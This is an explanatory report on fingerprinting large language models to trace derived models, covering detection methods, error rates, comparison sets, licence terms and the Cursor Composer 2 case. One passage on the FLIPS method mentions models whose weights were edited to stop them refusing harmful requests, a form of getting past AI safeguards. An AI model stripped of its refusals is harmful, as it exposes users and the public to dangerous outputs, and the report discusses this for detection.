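A later method extracts more information from a single reply. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *One Sequence Is Enough*, ask a model for 294 numbers between 1 and 355 and use a trained classifier to identify which of 51 models wrote the list. The classifier was right 92.7% of the time with one list and 97.1% with four. However, it has to choose one of the 51, so it would misattribute a list from any other model.

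### An independent comparison

Most results so far come from researchers testing their own methods on models they chose. Shao and colleagues built a common benchmark, LeaFBench, with 13 base models and 149 suspects. The suspects include retrained, quantized and merged models, as well as unchanged models with different instructions or settings. The table gives the AUC of two white-box and two text-only methods on suspects with changed weights. MET is the method that compares the distributions of longer replies.

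| Change to the base model | HuRef (white-box) | REEF (white-box) | TRAP (text only) | MET (text only) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training to follow instructions | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.757 | 0.725 |
| Other fine-tuning | 0.984 | 0.843 | 0.619 | 0.505 |
| Fine-tuning with small add-ons such as LoRA | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.661 | 0.509 |
| Quantization | 1.000 | 0.851 | 0.743 | 0.589 |
| Merging | 0.985 | 0.936 | 0.670 | 0.568 |
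| Distillation | 1.000 | 0.843 | 0.567 | 0.561 |

HuRef compares weights, so its perfect result for distillation implies that the distilled models started from the base models' weights and were then trained on another model's answers. This makes them derived models, and the text-only methods mostly failed to recognise them.

Changing the suspect model's setup reduced TRAP's performance less than changing its weights. TRAP's AUC was between 0.70 and 0.77 when the suspect had different instructions, sampling settings or retrieved documents. The type of base model mattered more. For Qwen2.5-14B, TRAP scored 0.889 with the chat version as the base model but only 0.504 with the version that had received only initial training. Shao and colleagues think this is because models trained to follow instructions respond more predictably.

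That comparison did not include any of the four main methods in this section. *SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent LeaFBench result for a text-only method that needs no training. It swaps neighbouring letters in a prompt and compares how the meaning of two models' replies shifts. With 200 replies per model, its AUC was 0.776, and it identified 40% of derived models at a false positive rate of 1%.

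Stemma's 87.8% is far higher, but it comes from different models. All three groups of researchers tested ZeroPrint, an older method that also alters prompts, so its scores give a rough idea of how difficult each test was. Its AUC was about 0.72 on LeaFBench, 0.62 on Stemma's pairs and between 0.69 and 0.83 in the TOPF experiments. Stemma's pairs were therefore probably no easier than LeaFBench, and its lead is probably real. Some of TOPF's base models may have been easier. Running both methods on LeaFBench would allow a direct comparison.

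### When are logprobs worth asking for?

| Method | Queries to the suspect | Length of each reply | What the auditor needs from the base model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next-word matching | 500 to 3,000 | One token | Text |
| TOPF | 20 | Up to about 1,000 tokens | Probabilities for any text |
| Stemma | 160, plus setup | A few tokens | Logits |
| One-word answers | 120 to 600 | One word | Text |
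| LLMPrint, text only | 30,000 | One token | Weights |

The main drawback of working without logprobs is now uncertainty about which results will hold up on an unfamiliar service, because performance varies so much with the base model, the prompt format and the kind of retraining. The number of queries is no longer as large a problem, since TOPF and Stemma send fewer than LLMPrint does with logprobs.

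Logprobs help most when a method has to estimate probabilities by counting answers. The distance of 0.140 between two halves of the same model's one-word answers is probably mostly sampling noise, because each half has only about 15 answers per question. A top-20 list of logprobs would show most of the distribution of answers to a question in one query. Logprobs would also directly show the most probable token, which next-word matching needs, even if the service picks tokens at random.

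Logprobs add less when the auditor has chosen good questions. Zhang and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the two Qwen suspects gave to each answer option. On the selected questions, the similarity was 0.80 for the related model and 0.33 for the unrelated one. The plain answers separated them more widely, with 39 matches out of 40 for the related model and 10 for the unrelated one. This is only one pair, but it suggests that logprobs wouldn't have improved Stemma much on these questions.

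Reasoning models limit both kinds of access. Bruckner excluded models whose hidden reasoning can't be switched off, because the one word they return is no longer a direct sample. TOPF works well on reasoning models, but in the published tests the auditor ran the suspect models and could collect long answers. A commercial service that hides the reasoning would give the auditor less text to score.

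If a service offers logprobs, an auditor should collect them, because doing so takes almost no extra effort. If it doesn't, a text-only test is a reasonable way to decide whether to press the operator for more access. Logprobs are worth requesting if the text-only result is borderline, if the operator limits the number of queries, or if the auditor has the base model's training order and needs the suspect's probabilities for particular passages. If a court or regulator can obtain the weights, the auditor should ask for those, because no text-only method on LeaFBench performs nearly as well as HuRef.

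## How sure can an auditor be of a match?

Fingerprinting tests usually compare a score with a threshold. How sure an auditor can be of a match depends on how often unrelated models score above the threshold, and on how likely it was before the test that the suspect was a derived model.

### Base rates

Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 endpoints, ten of which run models derived from the base model. The test catches 95% of derived models and wrongly flags 1.5% of unrelated ones, the highest false positive rate in the main text-only experiment by Hu and colleagues.

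| | Endpoints | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Derived | 10 | 9.5 |
| Unrelated | 990 | 14.9 |
| Total | 1,000 | 24.4 |

Only 9.5 of the 24.4 flags (39%) are correct, so most of the flagged companies are innocent, even though the test correctly clears 98.5% of unrelated models.

The general rule is easiest to state in odds:

odds after a match = odds before × (true positive rate / false positive rate)

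Here the fraction is 0.95 / 0.015, or about 63. The same match means very different things for different suspects:

| Chance of descent before the test | Chance after a match |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 39% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 50% | 98% |

An auditor with a leaked email about the copying can start near the bottom of the table. Starting there because the suspect's answers sound like the base model's is riskier. An unrelated model suspected for this reason is more likely than most to pass a similarity test, so the 1.5% no longer applies to it.

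When derived models are rare, reducing false positives helps far more than detecting the few copies still missed. Raising the true positive rate to 100% would increase the share of flags that are correct from 39% to 40%, while lowering the false positive rate to 0.1% would increase it to 91%.

Headline measures can hide how poorly a method performs when false positives must be rare. In the benchmark by Shao and colleagues, TRAP had a higher AUC than MET (0.712 against 0.654), but with false positives limited to 1%, TRAP caught only 23% of derived models and MET caught 36%. Accuracy is even less informative. Each suspect in that benchmark apparently descends from at most two of the 13 base models, so a test that never flagged anything would be right at least 85% of the time, more often than TRAP, whose accuracy was 82%.

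The chance of a false match also grows with the number of base models an auditor tests. If an unrelated suspect has a 1.5% chance of matching any one base model, and the results are independent, an auditor who tests 20 base models has a 26% chance (1 − 0.985²⁰) of finding at least one match. The auditor should therefore report every comparison and correct for their number, as Nikolić and colleagues do.

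### What zero false positives can show

With logprobs, LLMPrint's prompts for gpt-oss-20b flagged none of 230 quantized models with other origins. The actual false positive rate could still be above zero. If it is p and the 230 models are independent, the chance of no false positives is (1 − p)²³⁰. For p = 1.3% this is about 5%, so the result rules out rates above 1.3% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones.

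The shortcut for this calculation is called the rule of three. After n independent trials without an error, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. For 230 trials, that limit is 1.3%, and an error rate that high would produce about 13 false flags among the 990 innocent endpoints. To lower the limit to 0.1%, an auditor would need to test 3,000 independent unrelated models without an error.

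Hu and colleagues also tested 463 models with further training and again found no false positives, which would lower the limit to 0.4%. But all 693 models were variants of the same five base models. If one quantized copy of Mistral-7B doesn't match, another copy probably won't either, so the second result adds little.

In the extreme case, where all variants of a base model behave alike, the sample contains five models and not 693. Five trials without an error are compatible with a true rate as high as 45%. (The shortcut is too rough for so few trials, so this figure comes from the full formula.)

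The answer lies in between. A standard correction for grouped samples divides the number of models by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of models per group and r measures how alike they are, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. The 230 quantized models average 46 per base model. If r is only 0.1, they count as about 42 independent models, and the limit rises from 1.3% to 7%. Testing more base models would therefore lower the limit much more than testing additional variants of the same five.

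### Choosing the comparison models

A test's false positive rate can change a great deal depending on which unrelated models it is tried on. In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran the next-word test by Nikolić and colleagues on models from 16 families. The test recognised 146 of 160 descendants and gave one false positive in 2,400 pairings of a descendant with another family's base model. In the original experiments on small models, many of them specialised, the false positive rate may have been as high as 17%.

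Shared training data can make unrelated models look related. Wu and colleagues measured how much the lists of likely next tokens overlap between pairs of models whose relationship is known. The scores below come from near the end of the network. The corrected score subtracts the overlap between the two models' lists for different prompts, which removes the effect of tokens that appear whatever the prompt.

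| Relationship | Overlap | Corrected | Pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same training data, but separate weights | 0.48 | 0.35 | 3 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 0.39 | 0.33 | 3 |
| Different sizes within one lineage group | 0.38 | 0.28 | 36 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 0.37 | 0.25 | 30 |
| No known relationship | 0.22 | 0.17 | 418 |

Models that shared only their training data scored at least as high as real descendants. The top two rows contain only three pairs each, but other comparisons support the result. RWKV-4-Pile isn't a transformer, but like the Pythia models it was trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. Its corrected overlap with Pythia at the output was 0.43, the same as between Pythia models of different sizes, compared with 0.15 for pairs with no documented relationship.

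A company that trained its own model from scratch on the same public text could score as high on output similarity as one that copied the weights, so an auditor who relies on similar output could falsely accuse a company of copying.

The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, also affects the score. Two models with the same tokenizer share many common tokens regardless of their origin. Models with different tokenizers may split the same word differently and so look less alike than they are. Cerebras-GPT was trained on the Pile, as Pythia was, but uses a different tokenizer, and its overlap with Pythia was 0.35. Wu and colleagues couldn't measure how well their method recognises related models with different tokenizers, because related models in their collection nearly always use the same tokenizer.

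A good comparison set therefore includes models from the base model's own family that don't descend from it, as Kim and Lee's did. It also includes models with the same tokenizer, similar training data and the same specialism. LLMPrint set its threshold using 13 models, three of them from Qwen but none from Llama or Mistral, so its calibration for Llama-3-8B left out some of the models most likely to cause a false match.

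The auditor should also check the comparison models' ancestry, because a model that merely shares an ancestor with the base model can raise the threshold and hide a real match.

The choice of inputs also matters. *SELF* (2025) found that REEF can give false positives with some sets of test questions. It also raised the similarity of two unrelated models from 28% to 95% under one version of HuRef by deliberately choosing the inputs, without changing either model. REEF and HuRef use white-box access, but an accuser who picks the prompts after seeing the results could mislead people with a gray-box test too.

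### Siblings and ancestors

If the test has ruled out coincidence and shared training data, the suspect may descend from the base model, the base model may descend from the suspect, or both may descend from a third model.

One of the five base models in LLMPrint's main experiment, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, shows how easily this can happen. It has descendants of its own, so it can serve as a "base", but DeepSeek built it from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. If a company trained the same Qwen model without using anything from DeepSeek, the result would be a sibling of DeepSeek's model and might match its fingerprint, because both inherited the same Qwen weights. It would be wrong to accuse the company of copying DeepSeek's model, even though the match was real.

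The experiment can't show how often this would happen, because its suspects were all variants of the five base models. An auditor working for DeepSeek should therefore run the same prompts on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and on several models that other developers built from it. If these match too, the fingerprint belongs to the wider family, but if only models built from DeepSeek's version match, the evidence that a suspect was derived from it is much stronger.

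An auditor can't reliably identify a model's base by picking the most similar candidate. Wu and colleagues took five DeepSeek models with documented bases and ranked 33 candidates for each by similarity. The true base was always in the top two, but it came first only once. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the base scored 0.57 and its official chat version, a sibling of DeepSeek's model, scored 0.58. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a newer and smaller Qwen model scored 0.27 and the true base scored 0.26.

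When Wu and colleagues removed the true base from the candidates, a model from the same developer came first in all five cases. When they also removed the base's closest relatives, the top two candidates were within 1% of each other in four cases. A narrow lead may therefore mean that the true base isn't among the candidates, although nobody has yet tested a cut-off for the lead on separate models.

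Naming several candidates would be more honest. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly sets aside candidates that stand out as close to the suspect, until it can no longer distinguish the remaining ones by their closeness. The candidates it set aside form the answer, which should contain every true source with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. The method needs a measurable gap between the sources and the other candidates, and halving the smallest gap it can detect takes about four times as many samples. The confidence level applies to the set as a whole and doesn't establish which of its members the company used.

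### Which model came first?

A similarity score is usually the same whichever model is compared to the other, so it can't show which model was copied from the other. TRACE, the gray-box method by Ogawa and colleagues, can show this, but not reliably.

An auditor who has the weights can do much better at telling which of two models is the parent by adding a third model from the same family, which Li and colleagues call a witness. Suppose each model's weights are a point, with the parent at (0, 0), one child at (1, 0) and the witness, a second child, at (0, 1). From the parent, the directions to the two children are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is 0. From the first child, the directions to the parent and the witness are (−1, 0) and (−1, 1). Their similarity is 0.71, because the direction to the witness also points partly towards the parent. Of the two models being compared, the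 one with the lower similarity is therefore more likely to be the parent.

This rule picked the right parent in 95.3% of decisions on 176 models. Distinguishing a parent and child from two siblings was harder, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on the two kinds of pair) of 82.4%. The reference answers came from descriptions on Hugging Face, which may contain mistakes.

The method also has a weakness that matters for copied models. If ρ is the cosine similarity between the two children's changes, and λ is the size of the first child's change divided by the size of the witness's, the rule works only when

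ρ < λ/2

λ is small when a company renames a model after training it only lightly. If the company's changes are a tenth the size of the witness's, ρ must be below 0.05. An auditor should therefore prefer a lightly trained witness when the suspect has been lightly trained.

Dated files can sometimes settle the question more simply. If they show that the base model existed before the suspect's training began, the base model can't have come from the suspect, though the two could still share an ancestor. A release date alone is weak evidence, because a company may finish a model months before releasing it.

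### Lineage, model and configuration

Even when the auditor has the right family and the right direction, "it's the same model" can mean several things.

| Question | What must be the same | What the test must ignore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same lineage? | Enough inherited weights to recognise | Retraining, quantization, instructions and settings |
| Same model? | The exact weights | Instructions and settings |
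| Same configuration? | Weights, instructions and settings | Nothing except random variation |

A copyright owner usually wants to know a model's lineage, but a regulator who has checked a service for harmful answers needs to know whether customers still get the configuration that passed. *FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of models whose weights have been edited to stop them refusing harmful requests. LLMmap, a text-only identification method, generally labels such a model as the original. That label is correct about lineage, but a regulator who relied on it would miss a dangerous change.

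FLIPS identifies configurations, which it calls instances, by how far their output departs from randomness. The regulator asks the service 32 times for a random sequence made up of two words, such as "car" and "sun", and converts each reply to zeros and ones. A classifier then uses 57 statistics of each sequence, many from a standard set of tests for random number generators, to pick the closest configuration in a database.

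Richardeau and colleagues tested FLIPS on 237 configurations of 25 models. It identified the correct configuration 77% of the time, while a version of LLMmap retrained for the task reached at most 33%. The configuration was harder to identify than the underlying model. FLIPS got the model wrong only 1% as often as random guessing would, but it got the hidden instructions wrong 25% as often.

New configurations were much harder to identify. When the researchers left 10% of the configurations out of the database, FLIPS recognised 41% of the samples from them as new, and only 23% of its "new" labels were correct. That second figure is low partly because fewer than one sample in ten was new. The new configurations also closely resembled known ones. In 91% of cases, the known configuration that FLIPS chose differed from the new one in a single respect, such as the temperature.

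FLIPS assumes that the operator isn't trying to deceive the regulator. Richardeau and colleagues compare it to a licence plate, which someone can forge but which still works for most cars. In a dispute over copying, a lineage match can't show that a service runs one particular release. A failed configuration match is also weak evidence against common descent, because a new hidden instruction alone could cause it.

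### Missed matches

A suspect model that doesn't match may still be derived from the base, most obviously because it was heavily retrained. On LLMPrint's prompts, the median derived model disagreed with its base on 39% of the word preferences, but a quarter of derived models disagreed on more than 53%. An auditor who has tested a method only on popular, lightly changed models will overestimate how often it detects heavily retrained ones.

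A merged model has more than one parent, so it can correctly match two base models or match neither clearly. Changing the system prompt (the operator's hidden instructions) can also make an auditor miss a match, as it does with Kim and Lee's likelihood test. A determined operator can defeat some of the other tests.

The strength of a failed match as evidence against descent depends on the test's true positive rate. A failed match multiplies the odds of descent by (1 − true positive rate) / (1 − false positive rate). If a suspect model has a 50% chance of descent before the test, and the test catches 95% of derived models with a false positive rate of 1.5%, a failed match lowers that chance to about 5%. With TRAP's results at a 1% false positive rate, the chance falls only to 44%, because the test misses most derived models.

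### What a careful report contains

Nikolić and colleagues point out that a company may start legal action because of a test result. Wu and colleagues advise against using a fingerprint score as standalone proof, and recommend reading it alongside the candidate ranking, the margins and independent information about the model's origin. A report that could damage a company's reputation should contain at least the following:

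- The threshold, the prompts and the list of base models, all fixed before the auditor queries the suspect. Leaving a dated copy with a third party would show that nobody changed them afterwards.
- The name and known ancestry of every comparison model. The highest score among them matters more than the average, because one unrelated model above the threshold is enough to weaken the case.
- The true and false positive rates, with the number of models and separate families behind each. If there were no false positives, the report should give the upper limit. It should also state how likely descent seemed before the test, and why.
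- The result of a second method that relies on a different trait.

The second method is worth the effort only if its errors differ from those of the first. In the example with 1,000 endpoints, suppose a second test has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent. Both tests would then flag about nine derived models and 0.2 unrelated ones, so 98% of the joint matches would be right. If shared training data causes false matches in both tests, they may flag the same innocent companies, and the second test would add almost nothing. Two tests of next-word preferences are a poor pair for this reason. The training-order test by Kuditipudi and colleagues would be a better second test where the owner has the records, because it doesn't depend on a sample of unrelated models.

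An auditor should claim no more than the test measured. In an invented case, the auditor might report that the suspect model agreed with the base model on 246 of 300 prompts, against a threshold of 207, and that none of 60 comparison models from 12 families reached the threshold. The auditor should add that the false positive rate could be 5% even if all 60 models were independent, and that the result can't distinguish a descendant of the base model from a sibling.

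The accused company should get the report before the public does, along with the prompts and raw scores it needs to rerun the test. The company may be able to name an ancestor both models share, suggest a comparison model the auditor overlooked, or produce training records. In the Solar case, the comparisons that undid the accusation came only after the accuser had published it.

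## How does knowing a model's origin help to enforce a licence?

Suppose a careful test leaves little doubt that a service runs a model derived from someone else's base model. To show that the company broke a licence, the owner still has to establish a chain of five points:

1. The service runs a derived model.
2. A licence covered the base model and binds the company.
3. A term of that licence applies to this company and what it does.
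4. The company broke the term.
5. The company had no separate permission.

A fingerprint is direct evidence only of descent. The evidence for the other four points comes from contracts, accounts, web pages and correspondence. Suppose the owner is 98% sure of descent, and would be 80% sure of each later point if the earlier ones held. The chance that all five hold is 0.98 × 0.8⁴, or 40%. A better test that made the owner 99.9% sure of descent would raise this only to 41%. Courts don't usually multiply probabilities like this, but the calculation suggests that the owner's time is better spent on the other four points.

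Showing that the accused company agreed to the licence can also be harder than it looks. Under Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), anyone who clicks "I Accept", or simply uses or distributes any part of the model, agrees to the terms. Making a derived model requires using the original, so evidence of descent is also evidence that someone agreed. But that may not have been the accused company, which could have bought the model from a supplier under a different contract.

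The same agreement lets developers own their modifications, subject to Meta's ownership of the original. A company that calls its retrained Llama "our own model" may therefore be misleading its customers without breaking that part of the licence.

### What the licences require

MIT and Apache 2.0, two common licences borrowed from software, let anyone use, change and sell a model. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) classes both as "permissive" licences, whose main obligation is attribution. Kimi K2.5, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, has an MIT licence with one extra clause for large products. Meta wrote its own licence for Llama, with more conditions.

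| Licence | Credit and notices | Size threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MIT | Keep the copyright and licence notice in copies | None |
| Apache 2.0 | Include the licence, keep existing notices and mark changed files in copies | None |
| Kimi K2.5 (modified MIT) | As MIT, but large products must also display "Kimi K2.5" prominently in their user interface | More than 100 million monthly active users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue |
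| Llama 3.2 | Display "Built with Llama", supply the licence, start a derived model's name with "Llama" and keep a notice in copies | More than 700 million monthly active users when Llama 3.2 came out; such companies need a separate licence |

The MIT and Apache conditions apply to copies of the model. A company that only answers queries gives its customers no copies, so on the usual reading it does not have to disclose that its base model is MIT-licensed. If the base model has a plain MIT or Apache 2.0 licence, the owner would usually have nothing to enforce, even with a perfect fingerprint match.

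Llama's licence covers hosted services because it applies to anyone who makes available a product or service containing the model. Its naming rule also covers models trained on Llama's outputs. A distilled model might therefore need "Llama" in its name even though it contains none of Llama's weights.

Licence terms can also change between versions of a model. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, describes a new clause in the licence for Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. A company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months. The K2.5 clause has the same dollar threshold, but applies it to one product's revenue in one month and requires only attribution. Moonshot therefore needs to know which version of Kimi a service runs to know which terms apply, but fingerprints are often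 poor at distinguishing closely related models.

### Evidence for each kind of breach

A missing credit is usually the easiest breach to document. For Kimi K2.5, the owner needs dated screenshots of the product's interface and evidence that the product is large enough for the clause to apply. Llama's licence lets a company put "Built with Llama" on a website, interface, blog post, about page or product documentation, so the owner has to check all of these before concluding that the credit is missing. It is best to take the screenshots before making any accusation, because a company can add the credit in minutes.

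To prove that a company removed a required notice, the owner needs a copy of the model that the company distributed. Llama's licence, for example, requires every copy to come with a text file containing a particular sentence. Anyone who has a copy can compare its weights directly with the base model's, so gray-box methods add little. The owner also has to show that the company, not someone who later reposted the files, left out the notice.

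Checking a size threshold requires user figures that outsiders rarely have. Llama 3.2's licence counts monthly active users across the products of a company and its affiliates in the calendar month before the model's release on 25 September 2024. A company that had 650 million users in August 2024 and passed 700 million that winter would not need a separate licence for Llama 3.2, however much it grew. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* has the same threshold but counts users at Llama 4's release date, so the same company could need permission for Llama 4. The Kimi K2.5 clause has no fixed date, so a product that grows past the limit presumably has to add the credit at that point.

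If a licence bars commercial use, an invoice for access to the service may be enough to show a breach. Bans on particular uses, such as the restriction on sexually explicit content in Google's terms for its Gemma models (*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, 2025), are much harder to enforce. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) found that 12.1% of the Hugging Face models it analysed had licences with such behavioural restrictions, known as RAIL licences, while 61.5% had ordinary open-source licences.

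To prove a breach of this kind, the owner needs advertisements, customer contracts or logs that show what the operator or its customers did with the model. An auditor who gets the service to give a forbidden answer has shown only that the model can produce one. *New Tools are Needed* is right that owners lack good ways to track such breaches. Fingerprinting won't provide one, since a good fingerprint gives the same result whatever people use the model for.

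### Composer 2

Anysphere, the American company that makes the popular AI coding tool Cursor, released a coding model called Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. Anysphere said it had further trained an existing base model but didn't name it, according to a later letter to the company from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China. Within hours, an independent developer inspecting Cursor's API traffic found an internal model identifier that pointed to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits the discovery to Moonshot employees. Anysphere then confirmed the origin, and its co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi from the start.

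A leaked name identified the model's origin without a fingerprint. It also included the exact version, which a fingerprint might not have revealed. Such names can be wrong, because the operator chooses the identifier and could leave an old one in place after switching models. A fingerprint would therefore have been a useful check if Anysphere had denied the connection.

Composer 2 would have been hard to test, though, because tests such as LLMPrint are most likely to miss descendants that have had extensive specialised retraining. Lee Robinson, a Cursor employee, said that only about a quarter of Composer 2's pretraining came from the base model. Sanger had described it as a model for code alone, which couldn't write poems or help with taxes.

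Once the origin was known, critics pointed to the display clause in Kimi K2.5's licence. According to the House letter, Cursor had more than a million daily users, so it was presumably far below the limit of 100 million a month. It also had more than 50,000 business customers, and an average of $400 a month from each would bring it to the revenue limit of $20 million a month. That seems plausible, but the model's owner would need Cursor's accounts to prove it. It is also debatable whether the product is Cursor as a whole, in which case every subscription counts, or Composer 2 alone, in which case the total would be smaller.

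Moonshot then made the question largely irrelevant. In a 20 March post congratulating the Cursor team, it said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, which hosts models for other companies, under an "authorized commercial partnership" (reproduced in Willison, 2026).

| What an owner would have to show | What is known about Composer 2 |
| --- | --- |
| Descent | Anysphere confirmed it |
| A licence that binds the company | Kimi K2.5 had a public licence, but The Decoder reports that Cursor's commercial licence came through Fireworks |
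| A term that applies | The display clause, if Cursor's revenue was high enough and the public licence governed its use |
| A breach of that term | Anysphere didn't credit Kimi at launch |
| No separate permission | Moonshot called the use authorised |

Moonshot didn't say in its post whether the partnership released Cursor from the display clause. The contract may have replaced the public licence, or Moonshot may not have minded. Either way, the company entitled to complain had publicly approved. By then nobody disputed the model's origin, but this didn't establish a breach.

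An owner can avoid a surprise like this by first checking its own contracts, including any that let a hosting partner pass permission on to customers. A journalist or a rival company can't check those contracts, so they should be more cautious about alleging a breach.

### What the House committees wanted to know

The two House committees were investigating national security, so Composer 2's Chinese base model mattered to them whether or not anyone had broken a licence. (Their letter also repeats accusations that Moonshot had distilled American models, which is a separate matter from Cursor's use of Kimi.)

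The letter, dated 29 April, gave Anysphere two weeks to produce documents. The committees asked for Anysphere's communications with Moonshot and Fireworks about licensing and commercial terms, and for any discussion of whether and when to tell customers where the model came from. An owner trying to prove a breach would want similar documents but normally need a lawsuit to get them.

In their November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee warn that a company can download a model once, adapt and rename it, and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. They write that tracing these derived models is far harder than locating a piece of equipment. Their three case studies are Anysphere, Airbnb and DoorDash.

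According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the committees repeat that the public learned about Composer 2's base model only after an independent developer identified it. Bot Mutiny read roughly the first 20 pages of the 50-page report and found no allegation there that any of the three companies had broken a law. Faisal (2026) reports in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* that Anysphere told the committees it plans to explore phasing out Chinese models with public weights because of geopolitical risk.

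Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees recommend a standard for documenting where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the AI components in a product. Such lists would help auditors, because checking one declared base model takes much less work than searching through every possible one and is less likely to produce a chance match. To help enforce licences, the list would also have to include the terms under which the company obtained each model.

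### How often do licence terms get lost?

Developers also drop a model's licence terms when they use the model openly. Jewitt and colleagues took 9,112 popular models from Hugging Face and searched for their names in public Python code on the code-sharing site GitHub. They confirmed that 136,375 projects used these models, then compared each model's licence with the project's. By their rules, 35.5% of 362,424 links between a model and a project violated the model's licence.

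That figure depends heavily on the rules used to decide which licences are compatible. Under the rules behind the European Commission's Licensing Assistant, the rate is 3.2%, and under those from an earlier study it is 1.1%. Jewitt and colleagues argue that these older rules miss the conditions in licences written for AI models, so they added rules to cover those conditions. The added rules account for most of the difference. Of the 128,568 violations they counted, 85% involve a model with an AI licence used in a project with a permissive licence. Without these violations, the rate would be about 5%.

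Many of those cases may not be breaches. A project can publish its own code under MIT and still include the model's terms, as many AI licences require. It may also contain only a line of code that downloads the model, rather than a copy of it. The 35.5% is better read as the share of links that need checking. Most of the violations would also be easy to fix, since Jewitt and colleagues' software could suggest a compatible licence for 86.4% of them.

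A derived model can also have a different licence from its parent. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* examined 320,065 pairs of parent and derived models on Hugging Face and found different licences in 14.98% of them, or about 48,000 pairs. The changes were mostly from commercial licences towards permissive or copyleft ones (copyleft licences require derived works to keep the same terms). Some licences allow such a change. Gemma's terms, however, require developers to give every recipient of a derived model a copy of the agreement, so a Gemma descendant labelled only "MIT" is worth checking for compliance.

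In all these cases the base model is already known, so the owner would learn nothing new from a fingerprint. Neither study can show how often models have an undeclared parent.

### Where planted fingerprints help

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) describes an early proactive fingerprint for models that generate text. In most of its experiments, the developer makes up ten secret keys and trains the model to answer each with the Japanese word for "hedgehog". A key is a jumble of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens, followed by the word "FINGERPRINT". The training data also contains five ordinary instructions for every key, so that the model doesn't produce nonsense in normal use. Training a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on these 60 examples takes less than a minute on one GPU.

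The researchers planted fingerprints in 11 language models and report that later fine-tuning didn't erase them. The method has two main versions. One trains all the model's weights and can lower its benchmark scores unless the developer takes care. The other trains only the token embeddings and a small add-on, but checking for the fingerprint requires some of the suspect model's weights, so the developer needs the first version to check a model that is available only as a service.

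A planted key avoids several of the problems that make passive fingerprints hard to interpret. An unrelated model is unlikely to answer that jumble with "hedgehog", even if its developers used the same training data. A sibling that branched off before the developer planted the key won't contain it either. The direction of copying is also clear if the developer can prove when it planted the key.

If Moonshot had planted different keys in Kimi K2, K2.5 and K3, a service's reply to a key would show which version the service came from and so which licence clause applies. A developer could also give each business customer a copy with its own key, and so trace a leaked copy to a particular contract. *Instructional Fingerprinting* suggests that successive developers could each add a fingerprint, much as copyright notices accumulate in software under the MIT licence.

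The owner has to show that the secret keys date from before the model's release, though. Otherwise, someone with access to an unrelated model's weights could search for a string that makes that model output "hedgehog", much as LLMPrint searches for its suffixes, and present the string as an old secret key. A dated copy of the keys, left with a trusted third party before release, would rule this out.

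Keys also stop being useful once they are public, because an operator can block them. In this design all ten keys share one reply, so an operator could block them all by filtering out that reply. Using a different reply for each key would be safer. EverTracer uses ordinary news texts, which give an operator no odd strings to filter, but its result is statistical and depends on the suspect model's output probabilities.

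A key in Kimi K2.5 wouldn't have settled the Composer 2 case, though, because Moonshot's permission would have been just as valid even if Composer 2 had given the right reply.

### Using a match in a dispute

Public pressure was enough in some disputes. The Llama3-V team admitted copying and withdrew its model, and within about two days Anysphere acknowledged using Kimi. The House investigation was a formal proceeding about a model's origin, but the committees didn't need a fingerprint because they could rely on the leaked identifier, press coverage and Anysphere's own technical report.

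A fingerprint match matters more when a company denies using the model, because it can help to justify a demand for documents if the auditor can defend the test's error rate. The owner should ask for the record of which weights the training started from, the contract under which the company got the model, the user or revenue figures for the months the licence counts, and older versions of the product's interface. If the training record shows that the company started from the base model, the fingerprint is no longer needed to prove origin, and the lawyers can turn to the licence terms.

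After an owner successfully enforces its licence, a fingerprint can help check whether the company has stopped using the model. Under Llama's licence, Meta may end the agreement if a company breaches it, and the company must then delete the model and stop using it. Meta could send the same prompts to the company's service before and after the deadline. If the fingerprint still matches, the company is probably still running a model derived from Llama. If it no longer matches, the company may have complied, or it may have retrained the model until the test stopped working. Meta would need to inspect the new model to find out which.

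## Can these tests detect stolen or distilled models?

Licence disputes usually concern models that anyone can download. Developers also accuse rivals of stealing unpublished models, and people use "theft" to mean at least three different things.

| Event | What the accused company obtains | Does its model inherit weights? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copying secret weights | The files of an unpublished model, for example from a hacker or an employee | Yes |
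| Renaming a published model | Files that anyone can download, served under a false name | Yes |
| Distilling through an API | Answers to its queries, used to train its own model | Not from the model that gave the answers |

Descent tests suit the first two events because the suspect model keeps weights from the base model. If the base model's weights are secret, usually only the owner can run the test, but a match is stronger evidence of unauthorised copying because no public licence permits the copy. The match could still be innocent if the company is a hosting partner with lawful access, or if both models descend from the same published one. A match also doesn't show who took the files.

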